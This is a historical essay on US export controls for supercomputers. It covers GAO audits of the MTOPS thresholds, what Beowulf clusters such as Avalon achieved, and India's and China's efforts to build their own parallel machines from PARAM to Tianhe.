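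Gary Milhollin, who directed the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, objected to both tests. The Senate was considering a bill that would free goods from control if they had foreign availability or "mass-market status". Milhollin applied its criteria to five controlled items, including the precision switches that fire nuclear weapons and a special steel used in uranium centrifuges, and concluded that all five could be exported freely. He thought even North Korean rocket motors would meet the definition of foreign availability. Hoydysh answered that the bill let the president overrule such a result.

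Milhollin argued that export controls can be worth having even if some equipment gets through. Soviet buyers had often got Western equipment during the Cold War, but without training, manuals or spare parts, and some of it was junk within six months. He also put Tier 3 at about 5 percent of American exports of high-performance computers, too little to decide which companies survived. Hoydysh put it at 10 to 15 percent of company sales and expected China's share to grow. Milhollin's point about missing support is strongest for large machines that need the manufacturer's engineers. It applies less to the servers with two to eight processors that Hoydysh was asking about, since their owners could run them with little help.

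The bill's companion proposal would have cut Congress's time to review a new threshold from six months to thirty days. Johnson said that GAO's audit of the February 2000 increase had already taken about eight weeks and needed another four to six. Congress later settled on sixty days, which was shorter than the roughly twelve to fourteen weeks Johnson expected that audit to take.

### The 2002 audit of the 190,000 threshold

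The January 2002 increase was the easiest to check because the president's report to Congress named a product (the 32-processor Itanium server), ten companies and a date. GAO contacted all ten companies and found that only Unisys was making such a server. Others planned to start in 2003 or later, or had no plans, because they saw no software or customers for such powerful servers. A market research firm's data showed no shipments in the first quarter.

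GAO also found little sign of the demand that industry had described. In 2001 the Commerce Department received 16 licence applications for computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more. It approved six for China and rejected only one application overall. Japan, the other leading exporter, sold no such machines to China, Russia or India that year. Senior Commerce officials said they lacked the resources for a formal study of foreign supply. Yet the department had not accepted the argument from makers of chip-manufacturing equipment that foreign rivals were selling to controlled countries, even when they had evidence.

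The 1997 law required reports to Congress to cover military uses and their effect on national security. According to GAO, neither the earlier reports nor the new one did so. Defense officials doubted that anyone could compile a full list of uses, though the 1998 Stanford study had listed 172 for less powerful machines. The president's report stated that the computers would be of little or no value to countries without the knowledge to use them. It did not discuss China and Russia, which had that knowledge according to the reports supporting the 2000 increases.

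An Energy Department study concluded in April 2001 that computers with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more would significantly help China's nuclear weapons designers. GAO cited this finding as an argument against the new threshold. But an efficient computer rated below the old threshold of 85,000 MTOPS could already reach that level, so the finding is a stronger argument against the earlier increases than against the new one.

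The Commerce Department insisted its review had been thorough. It said most countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement wanted to drop controls on computer hardware, and that the slow market for one server did not change the wider spread of computing power. The State Department admitted several shortcomings in the analysis but still thought the conclusion was right, because countries could link smaller computers together.

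An audit could show that the Itanium forecast was false by checking whether the servers existed. Whether computers were controllable could not be settled in the same way, because that depends on how much cost and leakage a government will accept. A conclusion reached on poor evidence may also still be true. Johnson said in 2000 that the Stanford authors might have arrived at the right figure by luck.

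Parts of the Defense Department disagreed on the technical question of whether the State Department was right about linked computers. Two offices told GAO that countries of concern could use commercial clustering technology to build systems above 190,000 MTOPS, which made controls on individual machines ineffective. The Defense Intelligence Agency and the Defense Technology Security Administration thought such countries still faced serious obstacles.

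## Built machines: what Beowulf clusters could do

By 2002, when these Defense Department offices disagreed, American researchers had been joining uncontrolled computers into larger systems for eight years. Many had published what they bought, what they paid and how fast the systems ran. The best-known systems were Beowulf clusters, built from ordinary PCs, standard network parts and free software.

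### The first Beowulf

Beowulf began as a plan for a better scientific workstation. Managers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in Maryland wanted a $50,000 machine that could sustain one gigaflops, or a billion floating-point operations a second. Goddard's scientists worked with large sets of satellite data, which usually sat on a shared file server. Ridge, Becker and colleagues explain in *Beowulf* that a typical workstation had too little disk space to hold the data, so the same files had to cross the office network many times in one session. A group of PCs would have plenty of disks as well as processors.

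Thomas Sterling and Donald Becker started the Beowulf project in early 1994 at a NASA-sponsored research centre at Goddard. According to Bader (2026), in *Linux and High-Performance Computing*, they finished the prototype late that year with their colleagues John Dorband and Dan Jacob. It had 16 PCs with Intel 486 processors, which ran at 66 MHz until the team replaced them with 100 MHz versions at the end of the year. In a 1995 paper that Bader quotes, the team put the cost at about $40,000, roughly the price of a high-end workstation.

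The PCs exchanged data over Ethernet, the usual office network, which then carried 10 million bits a second. One such network was too slow for the processors, and switches, which let several pairs of computers communicate at the same time, were still expensive. Becker rewrote the network software so that each PC could spread its messages over two or more Ethernets at once, as *Beowulf History* describes. He could do this because the PCs ran Linux, which anyone may modify.

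The first Beowulf clusters were slow. Sterling and Savarese (1999), in *A Coming of Age for Beowulf-Class Computing*, give the earliest systems a theoretical peak of about 320 megaflops and a sustained speed of about 70 megaflops on demanding numerical work. NASA's *Computing with Beowulf* gives 50 megaflops for the first one, a twentieth of the goal. Megaflops and MTOPS are roughly comparable, so even the theoretical peak was only about a fifth of the 1994 export-control threshold of 1,500 MTOPS.

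But the design was easy to copy and improve. Sterling and Savarese pointed out that a new processor could go into a Beowulf within a day of appearing on a PC circuit board, while the makers of large parallel machines needed a long time to design a product around it. People who built their own clusters therefore got the industry's fastest improvements first.

### Loki, the HIVE and Avalon

Two clusters reached NASA's goal in 1996, one at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico and one at the California Institute of Technology. Each had 16 Pentium Pro processors and a newer Ethernet, ten times as fast. NASA describes this as one gigaflops for $50,000. The builders of the Los Alamos cluster, Loki, report a higher price of $63,000, but by August 1997 the same parts would have cost less than $25,000.

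Goddard's next large cluster, the HIVE, had 128 Pentium Pros and cost $210,000. One of its users, Jim Tilton, had a program that divides satellite pictures into regions such as forest, water and farmland. The program took 1.4 hours to process a large picture on the HIVE, and 1.8 hours on 512 processors of a Cray T3E, a commercial supercomputer.

The best-documented of these machines is Avalon, which Los Alamos researchers built in 1998 from PCs with Digital Equipment's Alpha processors. *Avalon*, by Warren, Hagberg and colleagues, lists every part and its price. The first 70 PCs arrived on 10 April with Linux already installed. Unpacking and cabling them took 28 hours of labour, and the cluster was running three days after delivery. It cost $152,175 in total. In September the team doubled it to 140 processors.

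| Cluster | Processors | Cost | Measured speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Beowulf, 1994 | 16 | about $40,000 | 0.05 to 0.07 gigaflops |
| Loki, 1996 | 16 | $63,000 | about 1 gigaflops |
| Avalon, April 1998 | 70 | $152,175 | 19.3 gigaflops (Linpack, on 68 processors) |
| Avalon, October 1998 | 140 | $313,082 | 48.6 gigaflops (Linpack) |

Linpack, the benchmark behind the Top500 list, measures how fast a computer solves a very large system of linear equations. Most scientific programs do fewer calculations per second than Linpack on the same computer. The full Avalon reached about 30 gigaflops on a program that follows the motion of molecules and 18 on one that simulates how gravity forms galaxies. Even at the lower speed, Avalon cost about $17 per sustained megaflops, compared with at least $570 for the first Beowulf.

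Avalon's Linpack result made it the 113th fastest computer in the world in November 1998. Los Alamos National Laboratory quoted Michael Warren, who led the project, as saying that the cheapest commercial machine as fast as the first version cost well over a million dollars. He and his colleagues calculated that only 12 countries had a computer faster than the full Avalon a year before it was ranked. Avalon was still thirty times slower than the fastest computer in the United States.

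Each of Avalon's PCs had a peak speed of 1,066 megaflops, so each would probably have rated below 2,000 MTOPS, the lowest American export-control threshold for Russia or China in 1998. The network parts were the kind that universities bought for their offices. A foreign laboratory with $313,000 could have bought a very similar set of parts without applying for a licence, unless the US government had named the laboratory as a buyer of concern.

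The price per gigaflop kept falling. *The Space Simulator*, by Warren, Fryer and Goda, describes a later Los Alamos cluster that had 294 Pentium 4 processors and a peak of just under 1.5 teraflops (1,500 gigaflops), and cost less than $500,000. That was ten times Avalon's peak for about one and a half times the money.

### Why clusters suit some jobs and not others

A cluster's performance depends heavily on the job's granularity, which is the amount of computing each processor does between exchanges of data with the others. Processors in a coarse-grained job work alone for a long time, while those in a fine-grained job must stop every fraction of a second to swap results.

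A simple model shows how much this matters. If a job takes W hours on one computer, then on n computers it takes about

T(n) = W/n + C

where C is the time spent on communication. Adding computers shrinks the first term but not the second. The speed-up is W/T(n), and Games, in his 2001 survey of military users, defines parallel efficiency as the speed-up divided by n. An efficiency of 100 percent means that no computing power goes to waste.

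Sending a message takes roughly the latency plus the message's size divided by the bandwidth. Avalon's type of Ethernet carried at most 12.5 megabytes a second. If the latency is a tenth of a millisecond, a message of 30,000 bytes takes 0.1 + 2.4 = 2.5 milliseconds.

Suppose two hypothetical jobs would each take 100 hours on one PC. The first is a search for the key to a coded message. Each PC receives a range of keys at the start and sends back its result at the end, so 36 seconds (0.01 hours) is a generous allowance for all the communication.

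The second is a weather simulation with 3.6 million time steps, each of which takes one PC a tenth of a second. After every step, each PC sends its results to four neighbours, which takes 4 × 2.5 = 10 milliseconds, or 10 hours over the whole run.

| Number of PCs | Key search (hours) | Weather simulation (hours) | Weather simulation with links ten times as fast (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
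| 10 | 10.01 | 20 | 11 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 11 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 10.1 | 1.1 |

With 100 PCs the key search runs 99 times as fast as on one. The weather simulation runs only 9 times as fast, because each PC computes for one millisecond and then communicates for ten. A better network would speed up the simulation, but another 900 PCs would make almost no difference.

Real clusters behaved much like this. Michael Gross, a physicist at Goddard, used the HIVE to test 96 theories of how the universe developed. He ran one theory on each processor, and the processors did not need to communicate. The HIVE finished in little more than a day, while he estimated that his old workstation would have taken three months. Tilton's picture program ran faster on the HIVE than on a Cray with four times as many processors, partly because the program also needed very little communication and partly because the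 HIVE's processors had larger caches, the small, fast memories that hold data in current use.

Code-breaking was the clearest example. In May 1998 Avalon joined a public contest to break a deliberately short cipher key set by the cryptography company Certicom. The 47 participants found the key in 25 days, after 21.6 trillion calculation steps. Avalon contributed more than any other group, running the calculation in the background behind other programs.

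The model underestimates how well clusters handle some fine-grained work, because it assumes a fixed problem size. On a larger weather map, each PC has a larger patch to compute. Doubling the patch's width and height quadruples the computing in each step but only doubles the border that the PC must share with its neighbours. This makes the job coarser-grained, so the cluster runs it more efficiently.

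Avalon's Linpack speed depended on the size of the problem. According to TOP500, the full cluster reached 48.6 gigaflops with 62,720 equations but only half that speed with 25,200. When the builders doubled the number of processors, they also doubled the memory in each PC, which allowed a much larger problem. Linpack speed rose from 27 to 33 percent of the theoretical peak, although efficiency normally falls as a cluster grows. Better software probably helped as well.

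A scientist who wants a more detailed answer can therefore often make good use of a cluster by enlarging the problem, but this doesn't help someone who needs the same answer sooner. Games noted that operational users usually have this difficulty because their results must arrive by a deadline.

### Paying for a faster interconnect

Cluster builders could also buy better links, the best known of which was Myrinet, a network for joining computers in one room. Sterling and Savarese credited it with about ten times the bandwidth and a tenth of the latency of the fast Ethernet in most Beowulfs, the improvement shown in the last column of the table above. Bader reports that in 1998 a Myrinet card cost about $1,400, nearly as much as the $1,600 to $1,800 PC it went into, while fast Ethernet cost about $225 per PC in a small system.

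Sterling thought a network should take about a quarter of the total budget, so he did not count a cluster with Myrinet as a Beowulf. Bader disagreed. In 1998, at the University of New Mexico, he built Roadrunner, a Linux cluster with Myrinet and two processors in each computer. It opened to scientists across the country in April 1999. He argues that ordinary Ethernet limited Beowulfs to jobs that need almost no communication between computers, and that designs like his became the model for later supercomputers.

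Bader is right that Ethernet held clusters back, but he is describing a rival to his own machine and somewhat overstates the case. Avalon used Ethernet, and its main programs simulated interacting molecules and interacting galaxies, so its processors had to exchange data throughout each run. They still reached 20 percent of their theoretical peak on the molecular program and 12 percent on the galaxy program. Commodity processors often did no better in the far more expensive machines that Games surveyed.

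The most powerful parallel machines had much faster links than any of these clusters. ASCI Red, which Intel built for Sandia National Laboratories in 1996 and 1997, used 9,216 Pentium Pros, the same type of processor as Loki. Its custom network carried 800 megabytes a second between computers, 64 times as much as fast Ethernet. The machine reached 1,340 gigaflops and cost about $46 million. A buyer who could not get ASCI Red could easily get its processors, but not its interconnect or system software.

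The argument over what counted as a Beowulf made little difference to export controls. Any customer could order Myrinet from a catalogue, and the Ethernet parts were cheaper still. Both kinds of cluster had far more computing power than any single computer in them.

### Livermore's analysis and GAO's finding

In February 2000 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, analysed the implications of releasing computers of 2,000 to 40,000 MTOPS to Tier 3 countries. GAO summarised the results that December. Livermore found that clusters of readily available parts performed up to about a third as well as the best parallel machines with separate memories. Connecting the computers added only 10 to 30 percent to their cost.

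Avalon's accounts are consistent with the second figure. The PCs and their memory cost $258,090, and the switches, cables, shelves and labour added 21 percent. The first figure is harder to interpret, but it probably compares systems of similar size, since Avalon was thirty times slower than the fastest American machine, not three times. The words "up to" also make it a ceiling, and a fine-grained program could perform much worse.

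Even if a cluster delivered only a third of the performance of a tightly coupled machine with the same peak speed, a cluster with three times as many processors could do the same work. Sterling and Savarese estimated that manufacturers' tightly coupled machines cost 8 to 12 times as much as a Beowulf with the same peak speed, so the larger cluster would still cost less than half as much. This holds only for programs that can use three times as many processors, and Sterling and Savarese warned that such price comparisons leave out the cluster's slower network.

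Livermore's analysts also reported that the software for clustering computers was widely available. Programming a cluster was the same as programming most commercial parallel machines, because both used the same system software, and computer science departments around the world taught the necessary skills. The analysts concluded that controlling single machines at levels clusters had already passed was inconsistent, and that ignoring this produced "a false sense of security".

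GAO agreed, reporting in December 2000 that the control system was ineffective because it could not stop countries of concern from linking many uncontrolled computers. In May 1999, a Commerce Department advisory committee had found that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, and Livermore had confirmed this. When GAO reported, the Tier 3 threshold was 28,000 MTOPS. The president's two reports to Congress in 2000 discussed clusters but did not count them when setting the thresholds, and did not mention that clusters exceeded the new limits.

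GAO's evidence that restricted countries were building clusters came mostly from India. GAO printed a photograph of a cluster made of ordinary PCs and monitors at the Jawaharlal Nehru Centre for Advanced Scientific Research. Another Indian facility advertised a new design that joined workstations with commercial links. That facility was on the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that might divert goods to weapons programs, so American companies needed a licence to sell to it. Officials at Los Alamos said that they were in contact with people who built such systems, and that China and India had the expertise.

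These examples show that Indian engineers could build clusters, which few people would have doubted by then. GAO did not report either cluster's speed or what it ran, so the examples do not show how powerful the clusters were or whether anyone used them for weapons. The evidence for 70,000 MTOPS was that such machines had been built somewhere, which does not establish that a country of concern already had one.

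The Commerce and Defense Departments broadly accepted GAO's findings on clusters but rejected its proposal for a panel of experts to look for remedies. Three weeks later, the Clinton administration announced rules that added no controls on cluster software. Lindahl (2001) pointed this out in *Fact Sheet on Export Controls on High Performance Computers*, a message to other cluster builders, and observed that Iraq could use an uncontrolled version of the Beowulf software to build a machine above the limit. But he thought controlling the software would probably achieve nothing, because a medium-sized cluster took so little effort to build.

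### How many PCs make 28,000 MTOPS

In August 2000 the fastest mass-market processors were rated between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS. On paper, a buyer could therefore reach the 28,000 MTOPS threshold by combining seven to ten PCs.

Adding up the performance of those PCs overstates what they can do together because, as GAO explained, the sum leaves out the time a cluster spends handing out tasks and exchanging intermediate results. The official formula's 75 percent rule partly allowed for this, but it did not cover computers on an ordinary network. Livermore's figure of one third, if applied to the sum, gives a larger discount.

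| Assumption | PCs needed at 4,000 MTOPS each | PCs needed at 3,000 MTOPS each |
|---|---|---|
| Simple sum | 7 | 10 |
| 75 percent for each processor after the first | 9 | 13 |
| One third of the simple sum | 21 | 28 |

Even under the harshest of these assumptions, 28 PCs are enough to pass the threshold, and Avalon had five times as many in 1998. The exact discount therefore matters little to whether a buyer could pass it, though it greatly affects how useful the cluster would be.

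Avalon shows how far the estimates can differ. Its 140 processors had a combined peak of about 149,000 megaflops. The official formula, which reduces the total for separate memories and slow links, would have counted them as about 52 processors, or roughly 55,000 MTOPS. Avalon ran at 48,600 megaflops on Linpack, about 30,000 on the molecular program and 18,000 on the galaxy program. The formula's figure was fairly close to the Linpack result but three times the speed of the galaxy program.

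GAO did not explain how the figure of 70,000 MTOPS for the largest clusters was calculated. It is less than half of Avalon's combined peak, so it may already include a discount of this kind.

The MTOPS rating had become unreliable even for single machines. Government, industry and university specialists who met in December 1997 found that actual performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two. The rating depended mainly on the processor's clock speed and ignored factors such as the time it took to fetch data from memory. By 2000, both officials and manufacturers were telling GAO that MTOPS was out of date.

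### Labour and problems that could not be split

Sceptics could accept these figures and still doubt that a foreign weapons institute would get much from a cluster. Los Alamos officials told GAO that operating one was harder than building it. A large computer centre may have hundreds of jobs waiting, and it has to schedule them and move their data between disks, networks and archives. Manufacturers sold software that did this automatically, but without it the staff had to do the work by hand.

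Sterling and Savarese, who had reason to promote Beowulfs, confirmed much of this. They called the available management software primitive and advised only organisations with some in-house expertise to build a cluster. No manufacturer would send an engineer when the system failed. Warren also says in Route Fifty's *DOE earns kudos for building fast supercomputer from spare parts* (1998) that "building it was pretty easy compared with programming".

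Avalon needed very little upkeep. Four people maintained it in their spare time, spending less than ten hours a week in total, and during three months in the summer of 1998 they did not have to replace any hardware components in the PCs. The building's air conditioning caused most of the downtime. It failed repeatedly and left half the cluster switched off over Christmas.

The two accounts describe different ways of using a cluster. Avalon had about ten people running large jobs and another fifty developing programs, so it didn't need the infrastructure of a national computer centre. Its builders were also unusually skilled. They had run Loki for more than a year, and they wrote their own software for passing messages between processors. It had about 2,000 lines, compared with 100,000 in a standard version.

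A weapons institute with a few important programs and some good programmers would probably have been more like Avalon than a national centre. Livermore's analysts pointed out that American laboratories paid manufacturers for support because skilled labour was expensive, but in India and China it was cheap and plentiful.

The other objection, that some problems do not divide well among separate computers, is more serious because extra staff cannot overcome it. Games found such a problem at a military forecasting centre, in a program that predicts ocean waves. The program used fine grids for some areas and coarse ones for others, so some processors had much more work than the rest. The attempt to convert it for machines with separate memories failed, and the daily forecasts continued to run on a Cray with four to eight processors. Bader quotes Gordon Bell and Jim Gray, a Microsoft researcher,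 who wrote that Beowulfs did poorly on programs that need a large shared memory.

Members of the Commerce Department's advisory committee and a defense official told GAO that clusters might also be impractical on the battlefield, where answers are needed quickly. The Avalon cluster drew about 18 kilowatts under load, and Sterling and Savarese estimated that shelves of ordinary PCs could take up twice the floor space of custom-built cabinets.

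GAO accepted that a threshold on single machines could still work for military problems that clusters could not handle. The president's August 2000 report had said that a small number of applications still needed traditional computers, but did not name them. Without a list, nobody could tell whether 28,000 MTOPS was the right level to protect those applications, or whether any of them mattered enough to justify the controls.

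## National case histories: India and China build their own supercomputers

Indian engineers had been building parallel computers from imported processors since 1986, more than a decade before the Indian clusters that GAO reported on in 2000. Chinese engineers had tried both imported processors and their own designs. These programs mattered for the choice of threshold because the lower bound of controllability depends partly on what a country can build for itself. They also gave critics of the controls grounds to argue that a country unable to buy a Cray would build a substitute, and that the United States would lose both the sale and any say in how the computer was used.

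### India buys a Cray

In the mid-1980s Rajiv Gandhi's government wanted a supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*, such a machine could calculate a ten-day forecast in five hours, while less powerful computers took more than 150 hours, or over six of the ten days being forecast.

American officials worried that the technology would reach the Soviet Union, India's main arms supplier, or that India would use the computer for its own weapons. They had asked for Americans to run the machine and for the right to inspect it without warning. India rejected both demands as an infringement of its sovereignty. After a year of deadlock, negotiators reached a tentative agreement in December 1986, reportedly without those terms. The two sides still had to settle on a model. India wanted a current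 one and had shown interest in a Japanese machine, while some American officials preferred to sell older technology.

The Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer* reported in October 1987 that India had asked for Cray's two-processor X-MP/24 but would get the single-processor X-MP/14 in a $20 million deal.

Sources differ on when the computer arrived. Goodman and colleagues date the installation to 1986, which must be wrong, since the sale was still uncertain at the end of that year. The best evidence comes from the owner, NCMRWF, the Indian government's centre for medium-range weather forecasting, which records that it chose the X-MP/14 in 1988 and dedicated it on 25 March 1989. India had started its own supercomputer program by then, so the program cannot have been a reaction to using the Cray under American conditions.

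Those conditions were strict. According to *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996), the computer stayed under direct American security until 1994, and the United States barred its use for space and nuclear research. A March 1993 Washington Post report by Stuart Auerbach, reprinted in *Delayed delivery obsoleted sn1205 before delivery* (2021), describes a 1992 Indian press story which said that aeronautical engineers had asked to use the Cray for urgent calculations on a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles, and that the weather service had refused. Cray's managers cited the story as proof that the safeguards worked. The refusal also meant that India's weapons designers gained nothing from the Cray and still had a reason to want another computer.

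### PARAM and the other Indian machines

In August 1988 the Indian government set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) and gave it three years to build a computer with a peak speed of one gigaflops. Patnaik, in *High Performance Computing in India and Far-East*, gives C-DAC's budget as 375 million rupees, or about $12 million. That conversion seems to use the mid-1990s exchange rate; at the 1988 rate, the budget was closer to $27 million.

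India had no factory that could make a fast processor, so C-DAC joined many slow ones. The largest version of its PARAM 8000 contained 256 transputers, British microprocessors with built-in communication links. Each had a peak speed of 4.25 megaflops, for a total of 1,088 megaflops. On real programs the machine reached 100 to 200 megaflops, about the theoretical peak of the Cray-1 from the 1970s. C-DAC's *Supercomputing in India* dates the delivery to July 1991, but Patnaik says August.

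By 1992 C-DAC's engineers considered the transputer too weak. They built the next model, the PARAM 8600, around Intel's i860, which had a claimed peak of 60 megaflops, and gave each i860 four transputers to handle communication. Sixteen of these units did as much useful work as the 256 transputers of the older machine. Goodman and his co-authors give the PARAM 8600 a peak of 1.5 gigaflops with 64 processors. At Patnaik's figure of 60 megaflops each, 64 i860s would have a peak of 3.8 gigaflops, so the two sources must differ in how they count the processors or measure their speed.

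According to Patnaik, C-DAC developed everything in PARAM except the chips. The work took more than 300 person-years and produced over a million lines of software. Every processor came from a British or American company's product line.

Several other Indian institutions built parallel computers in the same years:

- The National Aerospace Laboratories in Bangalore built Flosolver to calculate airflow.
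- ANURAG, a defence laboratory in Hyderabad, built PACE for aircraft design.
- The Bhabha Atomic Research Centre in Bombay, India's leading nuclear laboratory, built ANUPAM. Its scientists had first talked to C-DAC about a machine, but decided that they would be too vulnerable if they depended on someone else.

| Machine | Main processors | Speed (megaflops) |
|---|---|---|
| Flosolver Mk1, 1986 | 4 Intel 8086/8087 | not given |
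| PARAM 8000, 1991 | 256 INMOS transputers | 1,088 peak; 100–200 in use |
| PARAM 8600, 1992 | 64 Intel i860, by the usual account | 1,500 peak |
| ANUPAM, from 1992 | 24 Intel i860 | over 160 on an airflow program |
| PACE, program begun 1988 | 128 Motorola 68030 | over 30 on large problems |

The nuclear laboratory took the shortest route by buying standard circuit boards with i860 processors already on them from the Indian company Wipro and connecting them with standard parts. In 1995 Goodman and colleagues expected this to become the fastest way for a restricted country to build a computer. Faster chips had made circuit boards harder to design, because small timing errors spoil the signals. To attract more customers, chip makers kept the highest speeds inside the chip and sold finished boards, which made assembly much easier for the buyer.

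### Did American restrictions cause the Indian programs?

People who knew the programs said the restrictions were an important cause of them. Patnaik names delays in getting the Cray as a major motive for the national program, along with the belief that Indian engineers could do the work. Goodman and his co-authors mention the high price of foreign supercomputers and the conditions attached to them. Martin and Raghuram write that the nuclear laboratory and ANURAG built their own machines because the United States had blocked the use of the Cray for their kind of research.

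India began its supercomputer program before the dispute over a second Cray, which the best-known account gives as the cause. Around 1990, Cray built the $10 million computer for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. Officials in the Bush administration argued for two years about how to keep it out of weapons work, and India gave up on the purchase in December 1992. By then its technology was so old that Cray could not find another buyer and used it to test spare parts. In Auerbach's account, the Indian government grew tired of licensing battles and put $10 million into a supercomputer of its own. But the government had founded C-DAC in 1988, and C-DAC delivered the PARAM 8000 in 1991, while the second sale was still pending. The earlier dispute over the first Cray could have prompted the program.

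Some Indian work also began for other reasons. The aerospace laboratory started Flosolver in 1986 because its Univac computer could not handle the laboratory's calculations and laboratories abroad were building similar machines. Rajiv Gandhi asked his electronics department for a parallel-processing project in 1986–87, according to the newspaper Business Standard. The Cray sale was unsettled for most of that time, so his request could have come from frustration with Washington or from interest in a promising technology. In February 1988, four months after the two governments had agreed on the sale, the Indian government ordered another parallel computer, with a planned peak of 640 megaflops, from its telecommunications research centre.

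The experience of other countries makes it harder to argue that export restrictions alone led India and China to build their own supercomputers. In their paper with Russian specialists, Goodman and colleagues list a German company, Parsytec, that built large parallel computers from transputers. Germany was an American ally whose laboratories could buy a Cray, so engineers evidently saw the appeal of joining cheap processors even when they could import a supercomputer. Most countries that did face restrictions built nothing comparable. GAO counted 50 countries in Tier 3 in 1996, and its survey of suppliers found home-built machines in only China, India and Russia. Building one also required skilled engineers, money and a government that cared about the result.

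The export restrictions may have affected the funding of India's parallel supercomputers more than the idea of building them. *High tech competition*, an article on the India Environment Portal, quotes a complaint that Flosolver should have been India's first parallel supercomputer but could not get funds. Two years after the aerospace laboratory began that project, the government gave C-DAC 375 million rupees for a similar idea. The long argument over the Cray is a plausible reason the government became willing to fund the work, but so is the prime minister's enthusiasm for computers. The case that the restrictions mattered is stronger for the nuclear and defence laboratories, which could not get an American supercomputer on any terms.

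Most people who made the argument in public had something to gain from it. Lisa Kjaer, who handled trade affairs in Cray's Washington office, told Auerbach that the American government had "essentially created competition" for its own computer makers. Gary Milhollin, a nonproliferation campaigner, thought instead that India's need to develop its own supercomputer vindicated the policy, because a country's ability to make a weak weapon is no reason for others to sell it a strong one.

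Kjaer seems to have overstated the competition. By 1996 C-DAC had sold 30 PARAMs in five years, four of them abroad. At $350,000 each, the price Auerbach gives, all 30 would have brought in about $10.5 million, roughly the price of one Cray. Milhollin was right that India had spent a lot of time and labour on a computer much slower than the best American ones. But the United States had also lost its influence over what Indians did with their computers. India could use a PARAM in its nuclear program or sell it to anyone without asking permission. By 1993 two Russian research institutes had bought PARAMs, which contained British and American chips.

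### American servers overtake PARAM

The Stanford study found that by 1995 mass-market American servers had overtaken nearly all the computers that India, China and Russia built for themselves. Indian figures support this. C-DAC's next model, the PARAM 9000, was India's leading supercomputer and used processors from the American company Sun. According to Patnaik, it had a peak of 0.96 gigaflops with 16 processors, while a commercial server with the same number, Silicon Graphics' Power Challenge, reached 5.76 gigaflops, six times as much. Patnaik suggested that the Indian machines might still be cheaper for a given performance, but Goodman and colleagues expected competition to lower the price of American servers and remove this advantage too. They thought such projects would then be worthwhile for what engineers learned from them, but would not save money.

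C-DAC had planned to reach a teraflops, or 1,000 gigaflops, by 1998, but the PARAM 10000, which it completed that year, ran at 100 gigaflops. Its director said the design could be expanded to a teraflops, a speed that Intel's ASCI Red had already passed in the United States.

Indian customers returned to American suppliers once they could. The weather centre, NCMRWF, bought Crays in 2001, 2006 and 2017, with IBM machines in between, although Kjaer had asked in 1993 why anyone in India would still buy a Cray. These purchases suggest that PARAM was a substitute for a Cray mainly while Crays were hard to get. But the weather centre had never been the kind of user that American officials most wanted to stop, and its purchases are weak evidence of what the nuclear laboratory would have done.

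### Joining chips and making them

None of the main Indian machines required India to manufacture a modern processor. The one partial exception was PACE, for which ANURAG's engineers designed a chip, ANUCO, to speed up floating-point arithmetic. It raised the speed of each processor unit from 0.33 to 0.75 megaflops. The engineers then moved PACE to American-designed SPARC processors, on boards that a Bangalore company obtained from a French supplier, and each unit reached 4.5 megaflops, six times its speed with ANUCO.

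The Soviet Union had tried to manage without foreign chips, since Western governments restricted sales and Soviet policy forbade computer designers to use Western components. Goodman and colleagues report that Soviet factories could not reliably mass-produce chips with more than about 30,000 transistors, when Western microprocessors had over a million. Running processors in parallel did not make up for this. A few years after the ten-processor Elbrus-2 appeared, a single i860 microprocessor had nearly two-thirds of its peak speed.

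A designer with slow processors needs many more of them, and each one adds communication and another part that can fail. The Russian co-authors believed that better mathematical methods had made up for this very successfully in high-priority work, but they published little evidence that outsiders could check. Many Russian institutes switched to foreign parts once they could use them. One of these, Kvant, was building machines with 32 i860 processors by 1995.

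Export controls did not always lead countries to build good substitutes. The Soviet Union faced the strictest controls for the longest time and made many attempts, but India got further in four years with imported chips than Soviet designers had with their own. This suggests that access to processors mattered more than the controls on finished computers.

### China from Galaxy to Tianhe

China began with its own designs and later switched to imported processors. In 1978 a military university in Changsha, now called the National University of Defense Technology, set out to build a machine like the Cray-1. That machine, Galaxy-1, passed its official tests in 1983, running 100 million instructions a second. Galaxy-2 followed in 1992 with four vector processors and a peak of 400 megaflops.

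The PARAM 8600 had almost four times Galaxy-2's peak speed in the same year, but the difference in useful work was probably much smaller. Vector machines like Galaxy-2 often ran older programs at about half their peak speed, while PARAM usually reached between a tenth and a fifth of its peak. At those rates, Galaxy-2 would have done about 200 megaflops of useful work and the PARAM 150 to 300. But the PARAM was far easier to improve, because C-DAC could wait for Intel or Sun to make a faster chip.

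By the mid-1990s at least a dozen other Chinese institutes were building parallel computers, mostly from Western microprocessors. The best known came from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, whose Dawning line began in 1993 with Motorola processors. The Dawning 1000 of 1995 used the i860, and later models used AMD processors. The Changsha university also switched to Western microprocessors for its Galaxy-3, which appeared in 1997 and may have reached 10,000 MTOPS, according to the House Select Committee. The committee concluded that China could not mass-produce such machines economically and had no real supercomputer industry.

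Chinese buyers turned to American computers as soon as the 1996 rules allowed it. Companies exported 23 machines of 2,000 to 7,000 MTOPS to China without a licence in 1996 and 123 in 1997. In the first nine months of 1998 they gave notice of 434 more. Chinese factories assembled most of the PCs sold in the country, but over 70 percent of those contained American Pentium processors.

The table follows the main Chinese machines. The speeds from 2004 onwards are Linpack results from the Top500 list.

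| Machine | Year | Speed | Processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy-1 | 1983 | 100 million instructions a second | Chinese design |
| Galaxy-2 | 1992 | 0.4 gigaflops (peak) | Chinese design |
| Dawning 1000 | 1995 | 2.5 gigaflops (peak) | Intel |
| Galaxy-3 | 1997 | about 10,000 MTOPS | Western |
| Dawning 4000A | 2004 | 8.1 teraflops | AMD |
| Tianhe-1A | 2010 | 2,566 teraflops | mainly Intel and Nvidia |
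| Sunway BlueLight | 2011 | 796 teraflops | Chinese design |
| Tianhe-2 | 2013 | 33,863 teraflops | mainly Intel |
| Sunway TaihuLight | 2016 | 93,015 teraflops | Chinese design |

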